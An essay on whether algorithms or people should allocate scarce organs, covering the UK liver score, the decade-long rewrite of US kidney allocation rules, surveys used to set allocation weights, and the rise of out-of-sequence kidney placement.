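Paul Meehl, whose work did much to promote the use of formulas, also supplied the standard example against them. A formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula.

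Liver patients can have symptoms that a survival-based score doesn't measure. One patient quoted in the charities' response had an itch so severe that they could barely sleep and couldn't hold a job. That patient waited two years for a transplant.

The UK scheme does leave doctors room to help such patients. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to a nearby transplant center, which can choose any suitable patient. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants between March 2018 and September 2025 (1,699 of 6,623). PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors could use it to make up for the score's effect on them. This is good evidence for human discretion, since doctors seem to have used it to correct a fault in the formula.

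This remedy is limited, though. Such livers are roughly twice as likely to fail, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The policy lists facts a center should consider, including severity, age and size, but doesn't set how much each should count. A patient who loses to someone else at the same hospital therefore has less information about the decision than Meredith had. Discretion also brings back Dawes's worry about the people an exception displaces.

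Rules can allow for some exceptions. For one in ten of the livers that reach the main waiting list, chosen at random, the computer ignores the benefit score and ranks patients with unusual complications by how long they have waited. This handles exceptions that planners can foresee, but not unforeseen ones such as a broken leg. The argument for leaving the decision to people is probably most convincing in triage, where the nurse is looking at the patient and may notice something that no form covers.

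### Seven flaws in predicting people's futures

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and the prediction determines what happens to that person. They identify seven flaws:

- **Prediction and action.** Knowing that someone is likely to do badly doesn't show what would help.
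- **The wrong target.** What a model predicts often differs from what people care about, as five-year survival differs from years of life gained.
- **Changed circumstances.** The people a model meets in use differ from those in its training data.
- **Limits to prediction.** Much of what happens to people depends on chance and later events, so more data may add little.
- **Unequal performance.** A model may work worse for some groups, and adjusting the program doesn't remove the causes.
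- **Lack of appeal.** People need a way to contest decisions, but providing one uses up much of the time and money that automation was supposed to save.
- **Gaming.** People change their behavior to suit the score. If a score favored patients in the hospital, doctors would have a reason to admit them.

The four researchers examined eight systems, including tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that the criticisms applied to all of them. They concluded that redesign would not easily remove the flaws, and that developers should have to show that such a system is justified before anyone uses it. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, similarly want developers to consider whether a prediction task is legitimate at all.

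It is doubtful how far this applies to transplants, and the same four researchers share that doubt. The liver score is designed to predict what a transplant would change, which partly answers the first criticism. The researchers write in their essay on the score that health outcomes are much more predictable than crime, and that doctors can't compare thousands of candidates by hand in the time available. They see no automatic case against using an algorithm. They suggest collecting better data or adjusting the score so that the ages of recipients match what society thinks fair, rather than returning the choice to individual doctors.

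Triage is closer to their main targets, because a patient's condition can change for reasons nobody recorded on arrival. Collision avoidance is much further from them, because it involves forecasting where two aircraft will be in half a minute and does not involve assessing anyone's life or character.

### If the forecasts were perfect

If an algorithm could predict exactly how long every patient would live with and without each liver, the argument from exceptional cases would be much weaker, because the predictions would already account for exceptional circumstances. The complaints about chance, changed circumstances and unequal performance would no longer apply.

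Even perfect forecasts would not correct the wrong target. The example of the two patients assumed perfect forecasts, and the five-year limit still put the 62-year-old first. A perfect forecast of survival would also leave out the itch. But people chose what the algorithm predicts and can change it, so these faults don't show that a doctor should decide each case.

Weizenbaum's moral claim and the claim to a hearing both still hold, since neither was about accuracy. But if people choose less well than the algorithm, keeping them in charge means more deaths, and those who insist on a human decision have to say how many extra deaths they would accept. In air traffic control it is hard to see why anyone would accept any, because a perfect algorithm would harm nobody, so there would be no victim who needed a hearing.

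Transplant patients could still argue their cases, but they would have less to say about themselves. Meredith could no longer argue that she was sicker than her score implied, though she could argue that the decades ahead of her should count. She could also argue, as Trivedi had heard from patients, that younger people were often born with liver disease while older people more often developed it through drinking or other habits. Both arguments are about the rule, and if they are good, they apply to every patient in the same position. A hearing about one liver is a poor place to settle them because the patient who would lose it isn't present.

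## The case for delegating only under rules the public has helped to make

The best time to hear a complaint like Meredith's is when planners are writing the rule. Some people would then let an algorithm decide without a hearing for each patient, provided that people entitled to set its priorities did so openly and could change them later. They can agree with everything Dawes wrote about formulas and still object to one that a committee chose in private. Even if the formula's forecasts are excellent, nobody authorized the committee to decide how to weigh longevity against years of waiting.

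### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known account of what such openness requires comes from Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist. In the late 1990s they were studying how American health insurers decide which treatments to pay for. Reasonable people disagree about such limits, and no moral theory that everyone accepts can settle the matter, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a process whose results even the losers would have reason to accept. They called it "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions:

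- Publicity: the decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: a regulator, or the organization itself, makes sure that the other conditions hold.

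None of these requires a public vote, or even a patient on the committee. A panel of surgeons could meet them all by publishing good reasons and answering complaints. People who want the public involved therefore need a further argument, usually that surgeons know how long a kidney will last but have no special knowledge of who ought to have it. Robinson sees this idea in the Seattle committee. In a talk transcribed by Data & Society, a research institute, he says there was a lot to dislike about the committee but calls its approach "profoundly honest", because it treated the hard choices as belonging to the community and not only to technical experts.

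### Rewriting the American kidney rules

American policy gives patients a formal part in these decisions. The 1984 act that set up the national transplant network called for computers to match organs with patients, and the panel that worked out the details wanted "a broadly representative group" to develop the criteria. The network's bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families.

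Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) dates the start of the kidney rules' overhaul to 2003. By then the rules were hard to follow and often gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient who would not outlive it. Young patients often got old kidneys and later needed another transplant. The first serious proposal was to rank candidates by life-years gained, which uses the same subtraction as the UK liver score but without a five-year limit.

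This heavily favored the young. Simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a separate organization that analyzes transplant data, projected that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple and the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half.

In February 2007 several hundred surgeons, nurses, social workers, patients and donors spent a day discussing the overhaul at an airport hotel in Dallas. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, was the first speaker with neither a medical degree nor a PhD. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that destroys the kidneys over many years. He argued that the proposal would punish him for looking after himself, because the longer he kept his kidneys working, the older he would be when he needed a transplant. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face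 the same penalty.

Grawe had noticed that the rule would penalize good care, which is easy to miss in a survival table. A defender could have answered that he had already enjoyed years of working kidneys that a sick 30-year-old never would. Robinson reports that the planners abandoned the pure life-years approach after the meeting, but it is unclear how much Grawe influenced that decision. Robinson also credits the simulation, which made the effect on older patients obvious, and Stanford HAI describes a version of the proposal from 2008, a year after the speech.

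The next proposal, called 20/80, would have changed only which kidneys people got, leaving each group's chance of a transplant about the same. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the youngest and healthiest 20% of candidates. For the other 80%, donor and recipient would have to be within 15 years of each other in age. The federal government objected that using age so explicitly violated the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programs that receive federal money.

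The rules that took effect on December 4, 2014 kept the matching for the top 20% and went back mostly to waiting time for the rest. They still took age into account through the EPTS, a survival score that didn't run into the legal problems that a rule naming age had.

The planners also changed when the waiting clock starts. It used to start when a patient joined the list, which favored patients whose doctors referred them early. For patients on dialysis, it now starts when they begin dialysis, even if they join the list years later. Robinson's charts show that the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after the change.

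### What participation changed, and who was missing

Robinson concludes that the decade of debate created opinions as well as collecting those people already held. After the life-years proposal failed, the argument narrowed to how far the rules could extend lives without sharply reducing any group's chances. In his account, the process wore people down until they could accept an imperfect compromise they had helped to make, which he doesn't call a consensus. That is a modest achievement, but perhaps as much as anyone could expect when those who lose out may die.

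The public's influence is hard to separate from that of lawyers and professionals. A legal objection ended 20/80. Doctors and nurses, many of them African American, drove another important change, to give less weight to tissue matching. The proteins that matter in tissue matching vary with race, so matching tended to steer kidneys toward recipients of the donor's own race. This put Black Americans at a disadvantage, because they have about three times the rate of kidney failure of white Americans but their share of donors was no larger than their share of the population.

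Some people had no part in the debate, and some questions got little attention. Many patients with poor access to healthcare never reach the waiting list, let alone a meeting in Dallas. Robinson suspects that the patients who have time for a community meeting on a Tuesday evening are those who already have the best care. He also found that thousands of pages of debate hardly mentioned the geographic zones in which organs were first offered. Yet a patient's zone affected the chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter.

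In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from a nearby donor in New Jersey could go to someone farther away in that state. Ten years of consultation had barely addressed this problem, but within a week of her lawsuit, under pressure from the courts, the network replaced the lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital. It later did the same for kidneys.

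The network has since corrected another fault that the 2014 rules left in place. Hospitals had used an equation that overstated kidney function in Black patients, which delayed the start of their waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, and did not change significantly for everyone else. This supports Daniels and Sabin's demand for revision, since a decade of open debate had not removed the fault.

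### A score built from public values

By 2021 the network's kidney committee was designing a system called continuous distribution to replace the 2014 rules. It would give each candidate a single score for each kidney instead of sorting candidates into classes with hard boundaries. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists ten attributes that would earn points, grouped under five goals.

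| Goal | What would earn points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Meeting the definition of a medically urgent patient |
| Survival after transplant | A close match on one type of tissue protein; long predicted survival, when the kidney is also long-lasting |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, or an immune system, that makes compatible donors hard to find |
| Patient access | Being a child; having donated an organ; needing a kidney after a liver, heart or lung transplant; time spent waiting |
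| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor's hospital |

The computer would rate a candidate on each attribute, multiply each rating by the attribute's weight and add up the results. The committee's draft scale for distance gave full points up to 50 nautical miles, 85% at 250 miles and 25% at 500. If distance carried 10 points, a candidate 250 miles away would get 8.5 and one 500 miles away would get 2.5. To tie, the second would need six more points than the first from other attributes, such as waiting time. The choice of scale can therefore matter as much as the choice of weight.

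In the fall of 2021 the committee asked the transplant community which values should come first, and patients and organ procurement organizations took part in focus groups. The committee turned the answers into a first set of weights, which the registry simulated in 2022. The committee then described the results it wanted, such as no loss of access for patients with blood types O and B, and researchers at MIT used simulations to search thousands of possible weightings for those that came closest to producing them.

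It is probably better to ask people about trade-offs than about point values. Few of us know whether waiting time should carry 20 points or 30, but we can say whether we would accept fewer transplants for one group so that another could have more. However, the committee wrote the goals itself, and several of them amounted to preserving a group's existing priority.

In September 2023 the network's board decided that the project's score should also reduce the number of unused kidneys and out-of-sequence allocation, which means departing from the policy by giving an organ to someone other than the next person on the match run. These aims required new simulations. The registry tested nine combinations of models, and none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice.

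Before the committee could finish, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered a pause from July 1, 2025. HRSA argued in *Modernization in Action* (2025) that the network should address out-of-sequence allocation under its existing rules before writing new ones. That September, Lynch (2025) wrote in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* that the pause was mainly because money was short and other work on safety and fairness was more urgent. One member of the kidney committee was disappointed and thought that continuous distribution would itself relieve many of these problems, according to OPTN's (2025) summary.

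The pause appears to have lasted through 2026. HRSA's *A Year in Review* describes it as continuing until the network corrects the problem, and in July 2026 people were still commenting on a change to the lung score that was intended to help.

Lungs have had a score of this kind since 2023, and HRSA's early analysis linked it to a rise in out-of-sequence allocation. In November 2025 the board voted to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10 points to 15 (HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the old and new weights). This reduced the total for the other goals from 90 points to 85, so a goal worth 25 points became worth 25 × 85/90 = 23.6111, which is why the lung score has four decimal places.

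The board made the change as an emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months (OPTN, 2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, points out that the network's own lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points. Patients and a transplant hospital objected that early modeling had suggested more deaths among high-risk candidates. LifeLink of Georgia, an organ procurement organization, accepted the board's right to decide but wanted it to explain why it had overruled its experts. Defenders of the board can reply that out-of-sequence allocation bypasses the public's priorities altogether, so reducing it protects those priorities, but the board should have put that argument to the public before the vote.

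### Learning weights from choices

Another approach is to show people pairs of patients, ask who should get the kidney, and work out the weights from their answers. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Sometimes two sets give the same number of transplants but help different patients, so the algorithm must have a rule for choosing between them.

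The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about patients ought to count. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Behavior that affects health and general health came next. They then invented eight patients who differed in three ways: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day), and other health problems (none or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

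To turn choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If patient i has weight w_i and patient j has weight w_j, the chance that a random participant chooses i is:

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

In the paper's worked example, 100 people compare each pair among three patients. Of these, 63 choose A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. Only the ratios between the patients' weights matter, so A's can be set at 1. The best fit is then 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These weights predict that 1/(1 + 0.57) = 64% of people choose A over B, 71% choose A over C, and 59% choose B over C. The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable weights can't match three percentages exactly.

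In the real survey, the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a weight of 1. The same patient with a history of cancer got 0.236, a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily got 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank got 0.070. A weight of 0.236 means that about 81% of people would choose the patient without cancer, since 1/1.236 is 0.81. It doesn't mean that they value one life four times as much as another, so the researchers used the weights only to break ties, and never to give up two transplants for one favored patient.

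In simulations of five years of exchanges, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. With the weights, the most favored type of patient found a match almost twice as often as the least favored. Nearly all the difference occurred among patients whose blood types, or whose donors' blood types, made matching difficult. Replacing the weights with nearly equal ones that ranked the patient types in the same order barely changed the results.

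*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that a single set of weights hides disagreement. Some participants preferred the lower-ranked patient, but the algorithm breaks every tie in favor of the higher-ranked one, so a patient preferred by 81% of participants always wins. A lottery weighted 81 to 19 would reflect the split, although a patient who lost the lottery might find the result no easier to accept.

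### When people change their answers

All of this assumes people would give the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by showing people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs came up in every session. The 52 people analyzed in the larger of two studies departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs, but 12% to 14% of the time on the three hard ones. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

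One hard choice was between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, and another who would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. People chose the first patient 52.9% of the time. About one answer in seven goes against the person's own usual choice, so a majority that narrow could easily reverse if the same people were asked on another day.

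People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness, because they took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when their own priorities ranked the two patients almost equally. The researchers also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, not much more than the 73% for models of two different people. But models trained on the answers of a perfectly consistent imaginary person agreed only 89% of the time, so roughly half of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the method.

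Some of this noise cancels out when many people answer, as it does when several nurses judge the same patient. Freedman and colleagues' finding also helps, because a tie-breaking rule needs a stable order, not exact weights. Boerstler and colleagues think that a single survey may be enough where preferences are clear, but that nobody should set kidney allocation policy using surveys that don't check whether answers change. They also point out that the choice between two patients matters to those patients even when a survey participant has no preference.

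A better reply would be to treat the survey as only one part of participation. Survey participants changed their answers without learning anything new, whereas people in Dallas had just heard an argument. Clicking on one of two patients also gives no reason for the choice, and Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition concerns reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews that came closer to meeting it. The interviewers asked people to choose between patients and also to propose a system for allocating kidneys "for reasons you believe to be best".

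### Unfair majorities and slow committees

A stable majority may still want something unfair. In Freedman and colleagues' first survey, respondents supported considering a criminal record by nine to four, and contribution to society by seven to three. Both factors passed the researchers' test of having more support than opposition, and were dropped only because few people had mentioned them. A survey could therefore bring back the criteria that discredited the Seattle committee. The most popular factor was age, which the government had told the kidney planners not to use so openly.

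Supporters of public rules can answer that democracies limit majorities everywhere else, and that the relevance condition and discrimination law do the same here. This seems right, but the more that lawyers and ethicists exclude when they apply these limits, the less the public decides.

Participation is also slow. The old kidney rules stayed in force for 11 years while people argued about their replacement, and the delay hurt patients who would have done better under the new ones. Professionals tend to dominate, since they can hold up to three-quarters of the board's seats and they understand the formulas. Robinson found that even he couldn't follow the published documents without talking to insiders. He thinks it helped that the registry analyzed each proposal once and shared the results with everyone, so that patients didn't need their own statisticians.

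Involving the public delays the writing of the rule, but it doesn't slow the match run. Leaving the public out doesn't reliably save time, as the long dispute over the UK liver score shows.

The case for public rules is strongest for organs, because someone must lose and the supply depends on donors' trust. It is weakest for collision avoidance, because all passengers want the same thing from it. Triage falls in between. The public can't help rank the patients in a waiting room, but it could help decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed heart attack, a choice that machine learning doesn't remove. Robinson argues that complex systems aren't beyond public control, because "there's always a whiteboard somewhere" where people decide what the system should do, and the difficulty is getting into the room.

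## Kidney allocation: does following the ranking do better than departing from it?

Americans argued for a decade over the kidney allocation rules, which take up about 30 pages of OPTN's *Policies* (2024). A computer applies them in every match run to rank patients, and organ procurement organizations are supposed to follow that order. Between 2020 and 2024 they departed from it more and more often, until more than a fifth of transplanted kidneys from deceased donors were going to patients out of order. Researchers can use these departures to compare an algorithm's ranking with the choices of people who overrode it in real cases.

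### How the match run works

The computer first removes candidates who can't use the kidney and those whose hospitals have said in advance that they would refuse one like it. Even this step involves a value judgment. A kidney from a donor with blood type O could go to a candidate of any blood type, but the rules reserve it, with few exceptions, for type O candidates, who normally can't use any other type.

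The kidney's KDPI depends on eight facts about the donor: age, height, weight, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function), high blood pressure, diabetes, whether the donor died of a stroke, and whether the donor died when their heart stopped. Suppose a donor with high blood pressure, who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0, dies of a stroke at 55. The 15 years over 40 add 0.0092 each, and the five years over 50 add a further 0.0067 each. High blood pressure adds 0.1106 and the stroke 0.0743, for a total of 0.356. Raising e to that power gives 1.43, so the estimated risk that these kidneys will fail is 1.43 times the risk for kidneys from a healthy 40-year-old donor of the same build. The KDPI is the percentage of donors in a recent reference group whose risk was no higher than this donor's.

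The rules divide kidneys into four KDPI bands, from 20% or less to above 85%, and each band has its own list of classes of candidates. Everyone in one class comes ahead of everyone in the next, however many points they have. The list for the best kidneys has 43 classes. Near the top are candidates whose immune systems would attack almost any donor's kidney, people who once donated an organ, people who joined the list as children, and patients who are running out of ways to be connected to a dialysis machine. Most other adults near the donor's hospital fall into one of two lower classes, depending on whether their EPTS is 20% or less.

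Written out in full, the EPTS formula is:

raw score = 0.047A + 0.315 ln(Y + 1) + 0.130N + 0.398T + D × [1.262 − 0.015A − 0.099 ln(Y + 1) − 0.348N − 0.237T]

A is the number of years the candidate is over 25 (or 0 for anyone younger), and Y is years on dialysis. N is 1 for someone not on dialysis, T is 1 for someone who has had an organ transplant, and D is 1 for someone with diabetes. Each of these three is otherwise 0. The table compares the 52-year-old from the earlier example, who is nearly 53, with a 40-year-old who has diabetes. Neither has had a transplant.

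| | 52-year-old, no diabetes, not on dialysis | 40-year-old, diabetes, three years on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 27.88 × 0.047 = 1.310 | 15 × (0.047 − 0.015) = 0.480 |
| Dialysis | 0.130 | ln 4 × (0.315 − 0.099) = 0.299 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 |
| Raw score | 1.44 | 2.04 |

The older candidate's EPTS is 18%, low enough for priority for the best kidneys, but the 40-year-old's is too high because of diabetes. Without diabetes, the 40-year-old's raw score would be 1.14. With it, the score is the same as that of a 59-year-old without diabetes who has also spent three years on dialysis.

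The formula has at least one oddity. On the day the 52-year-old starts dialysis, the 0.130 disappears and the raw score improves to 1.31. The score then takes about five months to return to 1.44. This is probably an accident of fitting the formula to past recipients, but the formula is short enough for anyone to spot the problem. Keeping it short may have reduced accuracy by more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 suggests. The higher c-statistic, 0.72, came from OPTN's model of three-year survival based on transplants between 2012 and mid-2014, so a newer model might do better.

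### Two candidates, two kidneys

Within a class, candidates with more points generally come first. Adults earn one point for each year of waiting. Waiting time starts when they begin dialysis or when they are on the list with kidney function of 20 or less (a healthy young adult's is around 100), whichever comes first. A match on HLA-DR, a tissue protein, earns up to two points, and being close to the donor's hospital earns up to two more.

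Suppose both candidates have the donor's blood type, and neither has a hard-to-match immune system or a perfect tissue match.

| | 52-year-old | 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 1 year: 1.0 | 3 years: 3.0 |
| HLA-DR match | One mismatch: 1.0 | Two mismatches: 0 |
| Distance | 50 nautical miles: 2 − 50 × 2/250 = 1.6 | 150 nautical miles: 2 − 150 × 2/250 = 0.8 |
| Total | 3.6 | 3.8 |

If the kidney has a KDPI of 50%, both are in the same class and the 40-year-old comes first. If it has a KDPI of 15%, the 52-year-old is in class 28 and the 40-year-old in class 39, so the points don't matter and the 52-year-old comes first.

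The rules also use points to trade one good against another. Being next door to the donor's hospital instead of 250 nautical miles away counts the same as two years of waiting. A candidate whose immune system would reject 95% of donors gets 10.82 points, equal to almost 11 years of waiting, and one who would reject practically all of them gets 202.10. The scores are this high because such a candidate might not see another compatible kidney for years.

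### What people still decide

Even if everyone followed the match run exactly, hospitals would still choose whom to put on the waiting list and which kidneys to accept. Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of a plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reports the department's view that these practices vary widely. ABC News quotes Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, on a study that found about a 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly patients got a kidney. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or come from older, sicker donors. A patient whom one hospital won't list can sometimes get a transplant at another.

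Unverified records can also lower a candidate's priority. If a hospital hasn't verified one of the four facts in the EPTS, the computer treats the candidate as outside the top 20%. Without a verified dialysis date, the candidate gets no points for dialysis before joining the list, so the 40-year-old could lose credit for all three years.

The match run comes between two sets of human choices, so comparing allocations that follow its ranking with those that depart from it tests only the step of deciding who gets the next offer.

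### Out of sequence

A procurement organization that bypasses candidates on the list enters a code to explain why, and researchers use these codes to count out-of-sequence allocation. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that such kidney transplants rose from 342 in 2020 to 2,927 in 2023. By 2024 there were 4,595, or 22.6% of all deceased donor kidney transplants, according to Yu (2026) in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* Justin Wilkerson, who chairs the transplant network's working group on the problem, put the out-of-sequence share for all organs at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024 (*AOOS Workgroup Update*, 2025).

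Departures from the ranking are probably undercounted. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* found that some departures between 2021 and 2023 were recorded under other codes. HRSA (2025) described another gap in a letter to the network. A hospital accepts a kidney for one candidate but gives it to another of its candidates who ranks lower, and the procurement organization changes the first candidate's recorded answer from yes to no. The record then looks as if the first candidate's doctors turned the kidney down.

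Yu, a doctor at Columbia University, and her colleagues studied the departures by comparing kidneys from the same donor. Most donors provide two kidneys. If one goes to the next person on the list and the other goes out of sequence, the donor's age and health can't easily explain the difference. The study covered 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors with at least one kidney that went out of sequence. In about half of these cases, the other kidney went to someone in the proper order.

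Among these split pairs, the median position on the match run at which procurement organizations abandoned the list fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. The researchers' conclusion that organizations were abandoning the order almost immediately, before anyone could know that a kidney was hard to place, may be too strong. The median number of hospitals that had received an offer before the switch fell much less, from 14 to 10. One hospital can turn down a kidney for dozens of its patients at once, so a position on the list is a poor measure of how many doctors have looked at the kidney. Ten hospitals is still a meaningful number, though placing a kidney in order can't have been impossible if its twin was placed that way.

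The patients who gained were on average better off. Of those who received the out-of-sequence kidney, 29.1% had private insurance, compared with 23.0% of those who received the same donor's other kidney. They were also more likely to be older, male, white or Asian, and well educated, and 17.1% had not yet started dialysis, compared with 10.2% of the other group. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a procurement organization in a hurry calls a hospital that accepts quickly, and the hospital picks a patient who answers the phone, has recent test results and can come in that night. But the effect is much like that of the Seattle committee's preferences, and no public process approved it.

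Patients and kidneys did about equally well in both groups, so the departures do not seem to have harmed the people who received the kidneys. After statistical adjustment, the death rate among out-of-sequence recipients was 0.84 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02), a difference that could be chance. For the kidneys themselves, the ratio was 0.87 (0.70 to 1.08). The study can't show what happened to the people who were skipped, and their hospitals may not know that they were skipped.

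The practice became a scandal in February 2025, when *The New York Times* published an investigation whose headline described the transplant system as "in chaos". According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, procurement organizations skipped patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the rate of a few years earlier. The newspaper attributed part of the increase to favoritism and convenience.

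### Did skipping people save kidneys?

Procurement organizations defend skipping people on the list by arguing that a kidney helps nobody if it spends too long on ice while hospitals refuse it. If a kidney would otherwise be thrown away, giving it to the 300th person on the list takes nothing from the first 299. Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth, who study market design at Stanford, write in *Out of Sequence Offers* (2026) that organizations have been skipping people to combat a rise in unused organs. They connect that rise to a large increase in the recovery of kidneys of marginal quality, which need more offers before someone accepts. OPTN's *Accelerated Placement of Hard-to-Place Kidneys* (2024) reports that 3,869 kidneys with a KDPI above 85% went unused in 2023, or 71.9% of those recovered.

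Organizations also have their own reasons to hurry, because the federal government judges them partly on results. Mintz reports that in September 2025 it announced it was decertifying one for poor performance, the first such decertification since 1984. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, told HCPLive that workarounds are almost inevitable when such pressures don't match the system's shared goals. He also thinks hardly anyone disputes the need for some kind of rescue pathway.

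This is a good defense of skipping people for kidneys that would otherwise go to waste, but it fits many of the actual departures badly. Yu and her colleagues found out-of-sequence kidneys at every KDPI from 1% to 100%, and the typical KDPI hardly changed as the practice grew. Among the split pairs, most of the reasons hospitals recorded for refusing were not about the donor or the organ. The fastest route would have been to ask the hospital that had just accepted the twin, but the organizations sent the kidney to a different hospital in 85.7% of cases. The out-of-sequence kidney traveled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for its twin, and spent longer on ice.

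The paired study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show what share of out-of-sequence kidneys would have gone unused if the organizations had kept to the list. That share is the most important number, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. If it was 10% in 2024, about 460 of that year's 4,595 out-of-sequence transplants were extra, and the other 4,135 kidneys would have gone to somebody else. If it was 60%, there were 2,757 extra transplants, and the scandal would look different.

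National trends provide only weak evidence. Out-of-sequence allocation grew rapidly while more kidneys were going unused, so it clearly didn't solve the problem, though the waste might have been even worse without it. The practice then declined in 2025. By June the share of organs allocated out of sequence was down to 15.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and in November HRSA's figures showed a significant fall for all organs (OPTN, 2025, board meeting summary). If the practice had been saving many kidneys, one would expect more to go unused once organizations cut back, but Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the share discarded fell.

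That mildly supports following the list, but the evidence is weak. The number of deceased donors also fell in 2025, for the first time in over a decade, after reports that hospitals had prepared patients for organ recovery while they still showed signs of life. The Independent's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* reports that kidney transplants fell by 116 overall. If the lost donors had worse kidneys than average, or if organizations became more cautious about recovering doubtful kidneys, the discard rate would have fallen regardless of the order in which they offered kidneys to patients.

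Departures from the ranking began to fall before any new allocation rule for kidneys took effect, when organizations knew that officials and journalists were watching. This is hard to explain if skipping patients had always been medically necessary. Members of the network's board wondered whether the improvement would last once the attention faded.

### Updating the list instead of abandoning it

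Ashlagi and Roth think that part of the conflict between fairness and waste comes from a fault in the ranking. The computer fixes the order before the first offer, using the donor information available then, and doesn't change it when biopsy results and other hospitals' refusals come in. If a young donor's kidney turns out to have a poor biopsy, the system keeps offering it to candidates with long expected survival, who can wait for a better one and usually do, so time is lost with each refusal.

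As in Meehl's broken leg example, the person on the phone has information that the formula lacks, and is right to want to act on it. But a formula can use the same information if somebody enters it. Ashlagi and Roth describe research by Guan and colleagues that shows how informative refusals are. On average, 28% of the kidneys in the data went unused. The figure was 35% if one hospital had refused a kidney for several of its patients at once before surgeons recovered it, and 88% after five such refusals. After a refusal for a single patient, only 12% went unused, perhaps because a surgeon who considers one particular patient has already decided that the kidney is usable. Kidneys in the best KDPI band with at least three refusals for several patients at once were about as hard to place as kidneys with a KDPI between 61% and 85%.

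Ashlagi and Roth propose a priority list that the computer would recalculate after every refusal, so that the next offer always went to the person at the top and none was out of sequence. The list would avoid wasting hours on hospitals that were almost certain to refuse, but it wouldn't simply favor whoever was most likely to accept, since that would send the kidneys to a few aggressive hospitals. They also suggest giving older patients extra points for marginal kidneys, and asking patients whether they would rather have a lower-quality kidney soon or a better one later.

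They also suggest making several offers at once. Suppose a kidney will stay usable for ten more hours, every offer takes an hour, and each candidate has a 5% chance of accepting. Offering it to one candidate at a time finds a recipient in 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% of cases. Offering it to five at a time reaches 50 candidates and finds a recipient in 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%. If two accept, the higher-ranked one gets the kidney, so the faster process is no less fair. But surgeons would spend time evaluating many kidneys that then went to someone else. The real gain would also be smaller than in this example, since a bad biopsy makes all 50 candidates less likely to accept.

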